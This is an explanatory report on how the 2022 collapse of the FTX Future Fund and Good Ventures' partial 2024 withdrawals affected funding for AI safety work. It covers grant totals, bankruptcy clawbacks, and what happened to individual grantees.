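# The FTX Future Fund collapse and Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawals: what two funding shocks show about AI safety

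## The two funders and the two withdrawals

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals its developers never intended. In 2022, two private fortunes funded much of the independent work in the field. One belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who gave through the FTX Future Fund. The other belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The Future Fund ended within days when FTX failed in November 2022. In June 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a small set of areas, some of them related to AI, and continued funding the rest.

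AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and some governments run testing institutes. Philanthropy matters most elsewhere, for nonprofit research groups, policy organisations, some university work and training schemes for newcomers. Coefficient Giving (2025), which recommends most of Good Ventures' grants, attributed this to incentives, because a company that advances AI quickly collects the reward itself, while the risks are distant and uncertain and fall largely on other people. Tuna made much the same argument in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University. Both funders were explaining their own choices, and their argument does not establish what share of the field's money comes from donors. But the field's history supports the view that it depends heavily on them. Tuna and her advisers began funding it in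 2015, when, by her account, it was small and most people thought the risks speculative.

Much of this giving grew out of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. If far more people will live in the future than live now, a disaster that ended civilisation would also prevent all of those future lives, and work to avert it could matter more than most other charity. Bankman-Fried appealed to this idea when his fund opened, tweeting about the trillions of people who could one day live great lives (Blockworks, *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*). Longtermist funders pay for work on AI risk and pandemics, and for building the community of people who do it. Many of those people belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members give away a large part of what they have and try to do the most good with it. Fortune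 (2022) described Bankman-Fried as a prominent proponent of effective altruism. The movement also supports work on global poverty and animal welfare, as does Good Ventures, so longtermism accounts for only part of what either gives.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 as one arm of the FTX Foundation. In its launch announcement, it named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's main donor, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Ellison was co-chief executive of Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded. Wang was FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Singh was its head of engineering. All four donors' money therefore came from what was in effect one business, and if that business failed, the fund would lose all four at once.

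Four people ran the Future Fund at the start: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined within a few months. They planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year and said they could in principle manage $1 billion. They had no specialist grant officers. The team was too small to examine so many grants closely, and it treated 2022 as a year for testing ways of giving that would need little of its own time. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments through three channels.

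The team's preferred way of making grants was regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget from which to recommend grants. The fund set out the terms in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). Regrantors worked part-time and independently, found their own candidates and dealt with them directly. The fund screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with its charitable purpose, and then arranged payment. It paid regrantors based on the quality and volume of their grants and did not publish their names. It was less willing to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already routinely supported.

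The fund's regranting pilot grew in April from about 20 people to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. In its June progress report, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 168 regrants and said that it typically approved recommendations within 72 hours. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The team judged that most of the regrants were opportunities it would otherwise have missed, but this was its own assessment after three or four months, and it said that it was too early to judge many of the new projects.

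The open call worked more like an ordinary grant competition. Anyone could apply during three weeks in March, and the fund funded 69 of more than 1,700 proposals, about 4%. The team had hoped to attract technology founders and other outsiders, but the applications it wanted to fund came largely from people who already worked on these subjects or belonged to the effective altruism community.

The team chose the recipients of staff-led grants itself, as a conventional foundation would. It had made only 25 of these grants by June, but they accounted for more than half of the money. The largest one the fund gave as an example went to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants, so some of the Future Fund's money reached its final recipients through another funder.

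Readers of the launch announcement asked why the field needed this fund, since Open Philanthropy, the adviser to Good Ventures, already covered AI and pandemics and did not seem short of money. The team answered that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and its worldview very similar. It hoped that the open call and regranting would start projects that would not otherwise exist. By this account, the Future Fund added a second set of decision-makers with largely the same outlook, which was still useful to applicants whom Open Philanthropy had turned down or never heard of.

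### Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Good Ventures grants involve two organisations that people inside and outside the field often treat as one. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, employs the staff who look for opportunities, investigate them and recommend grants. Good Ventures has the money and decides whether to fund those grants.

The division goes back to the start of the project that became Open Philanthropy, which Good Ventures began with GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017. In the early years, when the project was still called GiveWell Labs, the two partners assessed possible grants together and Good Ventures made the "final call", as an early post on Open Philanthropy's website put it. If the staff thought a grant was important and Good Ventures did not, the staff might take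 it to another donor.

The procedure is more formal now. An investigator at Coefficient Giving examines a proposal. After conditional approval, a grants team collects the details needed to make the payment and meet any legal restrictions. Coefficient Giving then sends a formal recommendation to whichever body will pay, and that body does its own legal checks. These bodies include the Good Ventures Foundation and, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, its own public charity, a separate social welfare organisation and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold a donor's money for later giving).

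For most of the period in question, Good Ventures gave far more than the other funders. The foundation employs no staff. Good Ventures reported on its website that in 2023 it funded $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million of others that interested it, so more than 99% of its giving that year went through one adviser. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also depended on Good Ventures. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Tuna chairs the organisation, and she and Moskovitz are among its founders.

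The 2024 withdrawals showed that Open Philanthropy recommended grants but Good Ventures decided on them. Many grantees had seen this difference as a formality because the two were so closely tied. One commenter in the public discussion of the withdrawals wrote that Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had mostly appeared to them as "an aggregate blob". Good Ventures stated that it had made the decision to withdraw itself and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not. When Open Philanthropy told the effective altruism community about the decision, it gave digital minds as an example of where the two differed. Its staff had wanted to explore research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Open Philanthropy asked interested donors to get in touch.

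The foundation's most consequential choice is therefore which subjects it will consider. Once it rules out a subject, the staff have little reason to recommend grants in it, and no outsider sees a refusal. Other donors can in principle fund the subject instead. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2025, according to Stanford PACS, but it began working with such donors on a large scale only in 2024.

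### The order of events

- **10 November 2022.** The Future Fund's whole team resigned, a Thursday that Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, recorded the next morning. In an open letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the businesses behind the fund, and that it would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. They gave grantees an email address and offered to help in a personal capacity.
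- **11 November 2022.** FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States, which put what remained of its assets under the supervision of a court.
- **June 2024.** Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees immediately affected.
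- **1 October 2025.** Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and in a few smaller areas, among them macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-run prospects as a whole. Open Philanthropy played down the practical effect, since by then it was working more with other donors.
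- **18 November 2025.** Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Its partnership with Good Ventures continued, and it turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join.

### Why the two events resemble natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some groups and not others, so that researchers can compare the groups. Researchers need such events to study philanthropy because it is otherwise very hard to tell what a grant achieved. Projects usually lose a grant because a funder thinks poorly of them. If such a project then shrinks or closes, the cause may be the lost money or the weaknesses the funder saw. A randomized experiment could separate these explanations, but nobody is going to cut off funding to half of a research field at random.

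The collapse of FTX came close to that. It was caused by the failure of a cryptocurrency business and had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research on AI or pandemics. Good and bad projects lost their funder in the same week, and none had reason to prepare. Open Philanthropy's grantees are a plausible comparison group, since it supported similar work from a similar outlook and kept making grants. The match is imperfect because the Future Fund sought out newcomers whom established funders had missed, and because the scandal also cast doubt on effective altruism as a whole, including groups that had never taken FTX money.

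The fund also ran an experiment when it enlarged its regranting scheme. It partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants through a streamlined form. The trial was due to end around the start of October 2022, with a systematic review to follow. The team resigned about six weeks after the planned end date.

Good Ventures, by contrast, withdrew only in part, and the donors chose what to drop. They said they wanted to concentrate on work in which they felt "more bought in", so the areas that lost support already differed from those that kept it, at least in the donors' eyes. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, but the donors may still have dropped an area for reasons that would also put off other funders. In that case, the area's later troubles would not be due to lost money alone. This makes the 2024 withdrawals weaker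 evidence than the FTX collapse about the effects of losing funding.

In other respects, the 2024 withdrawal is easier to interpret than the 2022 collapse. It involved no bankruptcy or fraud, and Good Ventures still expected its total giving to grow. The 2022 collapse removed money from the whole longtermist field at once and left every surviving funder with more applicants. In 2024 only some subjects lost a donor, which makes it easier to observe whether a subject can find a replacement. Digital minds became eligible for funding again in October 2025, after about fifteen months, which allows a further comparison. However, Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to enter that area, so part of what the field lost in 2024 was money it had expected but never received.

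The two events are also connected. Discussing the withdrawal in the comments under Open Philanthropy's post, Moskovitz wrote that the field had seemed to be gaining a plurality of funders when FTX arrived, and that once FTX had gone he became "quite fixated on this topic again". (His account now appears as anonymous, but replies address him by name.) If his discomfort at being nearly the only large donor helped cause the 2024 narrowing, then some of what happened to the dropped areas is a delayed effect of the FTX collapse.

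## How much money was lost, and how to count it

Estimates of how much money the FTX collapse cost efforts to reduce AI and other long-term risks range from about $20 million to tens of billions of dollars, mostly because people count different kinds of money.

Suppose a funder promises a research group $300,000 in three equal yearly instalments and goes bankrupt after paying the first. The group will probably never receive the remaining $200,000, so the collapse costs it that money. It loses the first $100,000, which it may already have spent, only if the bankruptcy estate demands it back. The group may also have hoped for a renewal that nobody had promised, but missing out on one counts as a loss only against its own forecast.

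Investments differ from grants because the investor gets shares in return. If the investor goes bankrupt, the company keeps the money and the estate can sell the shares. FTX's leaders made both grants and investments in AI, and some press accounts added the two together.

### What the Future Fund had promised

The Future Fund's progress report of June 2022 is the most detailed account of its giving. In it the team put the 262 grants and investments it had made by then at about $132 million in all, and sorted them by subject as well as by channel. These are the figures for the two subjects that bear most on AI safety:

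| Channel | AI | Effective altruism | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 grants, $11M | 41 grants, $7M | 168 grants, $31M |
| Open call | 15 grants, $5M | 10 grants, $3M | 69 grants, $27M |
| Staff-led | 1 grant, $5M | 10 grants, $24M | 25 grants, $73M |
| Total | 76 grants, $20M | 61 grants, $34M | 262 grants, $132M |

(The team rounded its figures, so some columns are off by a million.)

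AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. The 76 AI grants averaged about $260,000, roughly half the average for the whole fund, and regrantors had recommended 60 of them. The effective altruism money was far more concentrated, with ten staff-led grants making up $24 million of the $34 million. Because the fund made many fairly small AI grants, the dollar total understates how many people in that field had been promised money.

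Most of the fund's money also went to a small number of large grants. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, or 83% of all the money, while the 119 grants below $50,000 totaled only $2 million. The large grants matter more for estimating how much research lost its funding, and the small ones matter more for estimating how many people suddenly lost an income.

The fund later published a higher total. Fortune (2022) reported that it had pledged $160 million. But according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short item in the cryptocurrency trade press, the fund's website listed two separate sums at 1 September, over $160 million committed by staff and over $50 million committed by regrantors. The total depends on whether the $160 million already included the regrants.

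The June figures suggest that it did. By then the team had committed $132 million and expected to grant about $25 million more soon, for a total of $157 million. If ChainCatcher's reading is right, staff-led and open-call grants grew from about $100 million to $160 million in eleven weeks, although the team had no plans for another open call in the following months. That is possible, but $160 million seems the safer total.

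The reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's main discussion site, gives a lower figure of around $100 million for the fund's lifetime grants. Excluding regrants, the June total is close to that, which may be how the lower figure arose.

### How much of it the fund had paid

All of these are totals of commitments. When Science covered the collapse in November 2022, it was unclear how much money the fund had distributed, and no public breakdown seems to have appeared since. Press accounts often did not distinguish commitments from payments. The American Bankruptcy Institute published a news summary saying that the fund "had spent" $132 million by June, although the team had just announced that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Fortune reported that Our World in Data, a listed grantee that publishes statistics on global problems, said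 it had never received the money.

The FTX bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, so FTX companies must have given at least that much to charity. That sum covers over 1,200 donations by the whole FTX group, and only some of them came from the Future Fund. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, a family foundation that Bankman-Fried set up with his brother Gabe. A total that combines such grants with the Future Fund's covers Bankman-Fried's philanthropy as a whole, which reached well beyond long-term risks.

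The evidence shows at most that the Future Fund had promised about $160 million and had paid an unknown part of it. The direct loss to grantees is the unpaid part plus any money they later had to return.

### How much of it was for AI

Published totals for the Future Fund's AI grants range from $20 million to about $32 million. The $20 million figure, from June, covers only grants that the team had labelled AI by the middle of that month. A later tally of the fund's grants database, which ran to the start of August, found about $32 million for AI safety, though its compiler had to decide which grants counted. Press reports generally gave about $30 million.

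One recipient can change these totals considerably. According to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*, Bankman-Fried gave $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the United States. That equals a fifth of the August tally and a third of the June one. The fund's only staff-led AI grant in the June table was about $5 million, so the $6.5 million must have come in several parts or at least partly after June.

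Community building complicates the count more than dates do. Many people enter AI safety through courses, fellowships and career advice, which funders often file under another heading. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, for example, lists grants to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, under effective altruism community growth. If all the Future Fund's effective altruism grants counted as support for AI safety, the June total would rise from $20 million to $54 million, or from 15% to 41% of the fund's money. That would be too generous, because the movement's organisations also serve other causes. The true share lies between those two figures, and the published categories do not allow a closer estimate.

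### The $530 million figure

The largest number in the press came from The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022), whose subheading said that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had "spent more than $530 million" to fight what they saw as the dangers of AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary that the education company DeepLearning.AI published the same month, reported that FTX had given or promised the money to more than 70 AI-related organisations, and that $500 million of it had gone to Anthropic.

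Anthropic is an AI company that does safety research and also builds and sells its own models. Bankman-Fried led its $580 million funding round in 2022, and FTX received shares in return. FTX's investment made up about 94% of the $530 million. That leaves about $30 million for some 70 organisations, an average of a little over $400,000 each, which is consistent with the estimates of the Future Fund's AI grants.

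Anthropic kept the $500 million after the collapse, and the shares passed to the FTX estate. The estate sold them in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026). Whether investing in a company that builds advanced AI counts as spending to reduce AI's dangers is disputed. Even if it does, the headline figure measures how much FTX put into AI, and it is more than ten times what AI safety lost.

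### The money people expected

The estimated loss is much larger if it includes money that the Future Fund had never promised to anyone. An estimate that circulated among effective altruists in the autumn of 2023 put the average loss over the coming years at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what the estimators had expected a year earlier. They supported it with the June figures, which showed $132 million committed and $25 million on the way in what they took to be about five months. At that pace, the fund would have given between $317 million and $377 million a year.

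The estimate assumes that the fund's first months were typical, so it could be too high or too low. The fund had been open for about three and a half months when the team counted its grants in mid-June, which would make the annual rate about $450 million. But the spring included a one-off open call and a backlog of obvious candidates. If the September figure of $160 million is the full total, the fund committed about $28 million over the summer, or roughly $130 million a year. The estimate also assumes that FTX would have stayed solvent and kept giving generously for years, and it counts promised money as paid. It covers every subject the fund supported, not just AI. If AI had kept its 15% share, the expected AI funding would have been between $20 million and $70 million a year.

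Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of future philanthropic funding for global catastrophic risks, mainly AI and pandemics, by more than half. Open Philanthropy had therefore expected the Future Fund to supply more than half of all such funding in the long run, counting its own grants in the total. The prediction may have rested on Bankman-Fried's wealth and plans. Fortune reported that he had committed to giving away his whole fortune, which estimates at one point put above $22 billion.

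It is debatable whether this money ever existed, because Bankman-Fried's fortune consisted largely of stakes in businesses whose value depended on a fraud. The field lost billions compared with what it would have received if FTX had been sound, but FTX never was. The field may have ended up with more cash than if Bankman-Fried had never entered philanthropy, and the gain would be whatever grantees received and kept.

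People still acted on the forecasts. Berger said that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's standard for such grants. It later asked the owner to sell. Grantees who hired staff or left jobs because of the same expectations made a similar mistake with much less to fall back on. The expected money is therefore the right quantity for explaining how the field behaved, even though it is a poor measure of what the field lost.

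### The size of the 2024 withdrawal

Nobody published a dollar figure for the areas that Good Ventures left in June 2024. Good Ventures gave only upper limits, saying that the exits came to no more than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also said that it was not ending any whole programme.

The 5% limit could apply to either of two totals. In March 2024, Berger put Open Philanthropy's annual giving at more than $750 million, 5% of which is about $38 million. Good Ventures' own figure for 2023 was about $579 million, 5% of which is about $29 million. The totals may differ because the two organisations count multi-year grants differently, or because Open Philanthropy's total includes money from other donors. The withdrawal was therefore worth at most $30 million to $40 million a year across all subjects, many of them unrelated to AI, and it could have been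 much less.

The 10% limit means that exits within AI safety cannot have exceeded about $5 million a year, since tallies of Open Philanthropy's public grants put its giving in that focus area at about $46 million in 2023. Some of the dropped work may have been in other focus areas, such as community building, which had their own limits.

That sum looks trivial next to the Future Fund's promises, and it was small for the field as a whole. But a grantee needs to know what share of the area's budget is gone, and a funder's percentages describe only the funder's own budget. If a funder gives *g* to an area each year and *G* in total, and the area's annual budget from all sources is *B*, the funder sees the share *g/G*. The area's dependence on the funder is *g/B*, which equals *g/G* multiplied by *G/B*. When the funder is much larger than the area, *G/B* is large, so a tiny share of the funder's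 giving can be a large share of the area's income.

Suppose a research area has a budget of $3 million a year, of which Good Ventures supplies $2.5 million. Good Ventures gives $579 million in total, so *G/B* is 193. Its grants to the area are 0.4% of its total giving and about 5% of its giving in the AI focus area, well within both limits. But they are 83% of the area's budget, so if Good Ventures withdrew, most of the researchers would have to find another funder or stop. Good Ventures could leave ten areas of this size, spread across its focus areas, and the withdrawals would still be under 5% of its total giving.

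The limits also leave out grants that had not yet begun, such as those Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to recommend on digital minds. A programme that would have grown from almost nothing to several million dollars a year adds almost nothing to a percentage of current grantmaking. The FTX case had the same gap between committed and expected money, but here nobody published a forecast from which to estimate it.

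### Both shocks against Open Philanthropy's AI spending

Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in those years is a useful comparison, although the historical figures are rough. Berger put its total giving in 2022 at over $650 million but gave no separate figure for AI. About 30% of its giving up to then had gone to longtermist work of all kinds. AI safety's share was about 12% over Open Philanthropy's whole history and about 6% in 2023. Applying those shares to 2022 gives an estimate of $40 million to $80 million for AI safety that year, which could be well off.

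The grants database total for 2023 is $46 million. An earlier projection, based on grants published by July, was about $60 million. Neither figure includes community building. For 2024 the database total is about $64 million, and Open Philanthropy reported committing roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research that year. These two figures were counted differently, so the $14 million difference between them can't be taken as the amount that went to AI policy.

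By this measure, the Future Fund was already comparable in size to Open Philanthropy. It had committed $20 million to AI in its first three and a half months and about $32 million by the start of August, which is 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2023. At anything like that pace, it would have matched or overtaken Open Philanthropy in this field within a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the Future Fund's relative size, because Open Philanthropy was giving less than it later thought right. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had spent too slowly on technical safety, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff.

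The 2024 exits were far smaller by the same measure. They could have removed at most 10% of Open Philanthropy's AI giving, which rose by about $18 million between 2023 and 2024, more than three times the largest possible loss from the exits. Work on better benchmarks for AI agents alone received roughly $25 million in 2024. The loss therefore fell on particular subjects and the people who worked on them, while Open Philanthropy's total funding for AI safety grew.

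## Who relied on the Future Fund, and what they did next

The size of a Future Fund grantee's loss depended on how much of its grant had arrived, and the harm the loss caused depended largely on whether the work had other funders. The fund's totals don't include this information, so the only way to learn who relied on the fund is to examine each grantee.

### Tracing a grantee's exposure

The fund listed its grants and regrants on its website. The site is gone, but journalists have used archived copies. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), Reuters counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with awards of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university-linked projects.

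These lists record awards, and an award may or may not have turned into a payment. Evidence of payment has to come from the recipients' own statements, or from the bankruptcy court, where the estate files its lawsuits and settlements. Other funders' grant databases then show whether a recipient had a second source of income. With those two facts, each grantee falls into one of six positions:

| Received by 11 November 2022 | With another funder | Without another funder |
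|---|---|---|
| All of the grant | Can set the money aside and continue, but may have to repay it | Must either spend money it may owe or stop work |
| Part of the grant | Has a gap to fill, and may have to repay the first part | Can finish only what the first part covers, and may still have to repay it |
| None of the grant | Has a gap to fill and nothing to repay | Stops unless a new funder steps in |

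Most of the information needed for this table is missing. Regrants often went to individuals, who don't publish financial accounts. Some money also went through other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, so a researcher could depend on FTX money without appearing on any list of FTX grants.

### How a clawback works

In a United States bankruptcy, the estate can try to recover payments the company made before it filed, a process called a clawback. A few days after 134 FTX entities filed for bankruptcy together, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts on the EA Forum as Molly, explained the rules to worried grantees in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). She stressed that she could not give individual advice.

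The more common type of claim, a preference claim, covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which here meant from about 11 August 2022. The rule stops a failing company from paying some creditors ahead of the rest. The estate does not have to prove fraud. The payment date counts, so a grant that the fund approved in May and paid in September fell inside the window. Molly thought the estate would probably ask for such payments back. One commenter had heard from lawyers that preference claims against Future Fund grantees were very unlikely to apply, though nobody in the discussion was confident.

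The other type, a fraudulent conveyance claim, reaches back two years under federal law and longer under some state laws. Two years before the filing was November 2020, well before the Future Fund opened, so every payment the fund ever made was within reach. The estate can bring such a claim in two forms:

- **Actual fraud.** The company moved the money in order to cheat its creditors.
- **Constructive fraud.** The company was insolvent when it paid, or became insolvent by paying, and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. The estate does not have to show any intent.

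Constructive fraud is a particular problem for charities because a donor gets little or nothing back for a gift. If FTX was insolvent when it made a grant, the grant comes close to meeting the test automatically, and even an innocent grantee can owe the money back. Grantees' best practical defence was often to question where the money had come from. The FTX Examiner (2024), whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the investigations into FTX, reported that the estate's lawyers negotiated at length with recipients, partly to establish that the funds had belonged to FTX. The foundation had paid its grants from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's.

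On 5 February 2023 the FTX estate publicly asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who did not. It also wrote to grantees individually and used a bankruptcy procedure to demand documents from those who were less cooperative. The estate had two years from its bankruptcy filing to sue, and that deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. Molly wrote in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the parties negotiate. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, although he doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers over a small grant.

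For up to two years, a grantee with FTX money in the bank did not know whether it could keep the money. If it spent the money and then lost a claim, it would have to repay out of gifts that other donors had made for other purposes. If it returned the money without a written release from the estate, it could face a second demand. Many chose to wait. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million. He told Reuters in 2023 that many of them would "sit tight". While a grant was frozen, it was of almost no use to the grantee.

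Most recoveries ended in a settlement, in which the recipient repaid all or part of the money and the estate gave up further claims. GiveWell, whose grant was unrelated to AI, described its settlement in unusual detail. It had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary, the New Ventures Fund, and passed all of it on to charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024, which implies that $125,000 in costs was deducted from its $750,000 half. It paid from unrestricted funds, and in exchange the estate gave up the right to pursue the charities that had received the money.

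Some grantees wondered whether they could repay their grants and then recover the money as creditors. A recipient who returns money to an estate can sometimes claim the same amount from it, and FTX's reorganisation plan forecast that general creditors would get back more than they were owed. But a charity arguably had no such claim, because it had given FTX nothing of financial value in return for the grant, and a settlement would probably waive any claim anyway. Grantees still waiting for money could also file as unsecured creditors if they had a binding agreement, but in November 2022 nobody knew whether there would be anything left for them.

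The estate rarely sued over charitable money. In its main case, it alleged that more than $71 million had gone to life sciences companies for Bankman-Fried's "personal aggrandizement". The defendants included Beckstead and the FTX Foundation, and by May 2024 the estate had settled with all of them except Bankman-Fried.

### Organisations that had received the money

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems act in line with human interests, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the center wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set aside the whole sum until it could return it responsibly. It had spent little of the grant, and other supporters were willing to replace the money. Open Philanthropy, which had supported the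 center since March 2022, later added $1.25 million over two years. The center returned the FTX money in 2024, less its legal and administrative expenses.

On this evidence, the center's existing work went on much as before, but it lost whatever it would have done with another $1.25 million. It did not hold itself up as an example, and said the moral question was harder for organisations that had worse prospects of raising more money and had already spent what they received, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

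The Center for AI Safety had received much more, at least $6.5 million in 2022 by FTX's count. On 25 October 2023, almost a year after the bankruptcy, FTX asked the court for a subpoena to obtain information about its payments to the center (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023). The FTX Examiner mentioned only one nonprofit from which the estate had sought information through the court, and it was probably the center. It is unclear whether the center repaid anything, and the motion does not show that it had done anything wrong or owed the money.

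Effective Ventures was the most exposed organisation with a documented outcome. It consisted of a British and an American charity that housed several effective altruism projects within one legal structure. These included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement and had received $13.9 million from the Future Fund, according to Fortune. After Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud, the group announced in *EV updates* that it had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

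That payment came entirely from money that had come from FTX and funds that another donor had agreed to use for it. No ordinary donations went towards it, and the projects could keep raising funds without having to tell donors that their gifts might be used for it. Effective Ventures also commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the group had known of the fraud. The group published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

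In the same announcement, the group said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become independent organisations, probably over one to two years. It had valued the shared structure because it made new projects easy to launch, but said that the events of the previous year had made the costs of centralisation "much more salient". Under that structure, a legal claim over one project's grant is a claim against the charity that houses all of them.

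The estate's investigators also wrote a memorandum on the Center for Applied Rationality, the legal home of Lightcone Infrastructure, which had received its own FTX money.

Outside AI, grantees responded differently even when they had received similar sums. ProPublica (2022) had received $1.6 million of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation. In December 2022 it promised to return the money and ended the rest of the grant, and eleven months later it reached an agreement with the estate. According to The Logic's *Ottawa's Heart Institute promises to return US$250,000 grant from bankrupt FTX empire*, the Heart Institute volunteered to repay, while Western University in Ontario said it would wait for a direct request before returning $150,000 for research on resilient food sources.

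### People who had been promised money, and small grantees

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 to cover tuition of about $33,600 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. None of it had arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. Reuters reported his case that April and described him as forced to drop out.

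His case comes closest to isolating the effect of the money. He had already won both the place and the grant, his work had not changed, and he had no second funder. The project stopped within three months of the bankruptcy. But this is only one case, and it may not be typical, because journalists look for people who lost something.

Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, also stopped her project, although she had already received all her grant money. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes the two grants, totalling $33,000, which she received through a regrantor in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts who could do work like hers. She stopped as soon as rumours about FTX began, having spent about 80% of the money on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out. Stopping was easy, she wrote, because she was used to balancing several clients and kept savings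 for gaps between them. Another grantee she knew had quit a job and moved to a different country, relying on FTX money, and then had to pay to move home and start again.

Neither of the two projects that ended was AI safety research in a strict sense, though regrants funded many independent AI safety researchers. The two projects are better evidence of how individuals fared than of what research the field lost.

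Elizabeth's payments fell outside the 90-day window. The estate sent her at most one email, which she took for a scam, and after November 2024 she was legally free to keep what was left. Instead, she tried for months to return it to the estate. She got no answer, so she planned to give it to Feeding America, a food charity.

She argued that letting people keep stolen money whenever it funds something good rewards theft for a good cause. She made an exception for money already spent or earned, such as a salary for work done or the cost of moving home. She thought the unspent fifth belonged to FTX's victims, and that inventing a new project to use it up would still reward the theft. A commenter wanted to treat charities more strictly than individuals, because someone who works for a grant gives up other paid work, whereas a cancer charity that spends $500,000 of stolen money on cancer research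 has only done what it exists to do, and is little worse off for repaying it.

The estate expected to repay customers about 120% of their claims, so one could object that there was no longer anyone to compensate. Elizabeth pointed out that the estate valued those claims at crypto prices on the date of the bankruptcy, and that bitcoin had since risen about sixfold. The Alignment Research Center had left room to change its mind if customers were "unexpectedly made whole", but it still returned its grant.

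Small grantees who hoped the estate would overlook them were mostly right in the end, but they could not have known it. In *FTX Examiner Report*, a commentary on the examiner's findings, Molly wrote that many people with grants below $50,000 had received clawback letters. By then the estate's lawyers had concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered. Small grants had made up a tiny part of the Future Fund's money.

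### Grantees with no known outcome

The estate's lawyers contacted more than 300 nonprofits, which had together received over $200 million from the FTX group. By March 2024, the estate had recovered $70 million from a little over 50 of them, leaving roughly 250 nonprofits and about $130 million with no reported recovery. Some of the remaining nonprofits settled later, as GiveWell did. Others may have kept the money or shown that it had not come from FTX.

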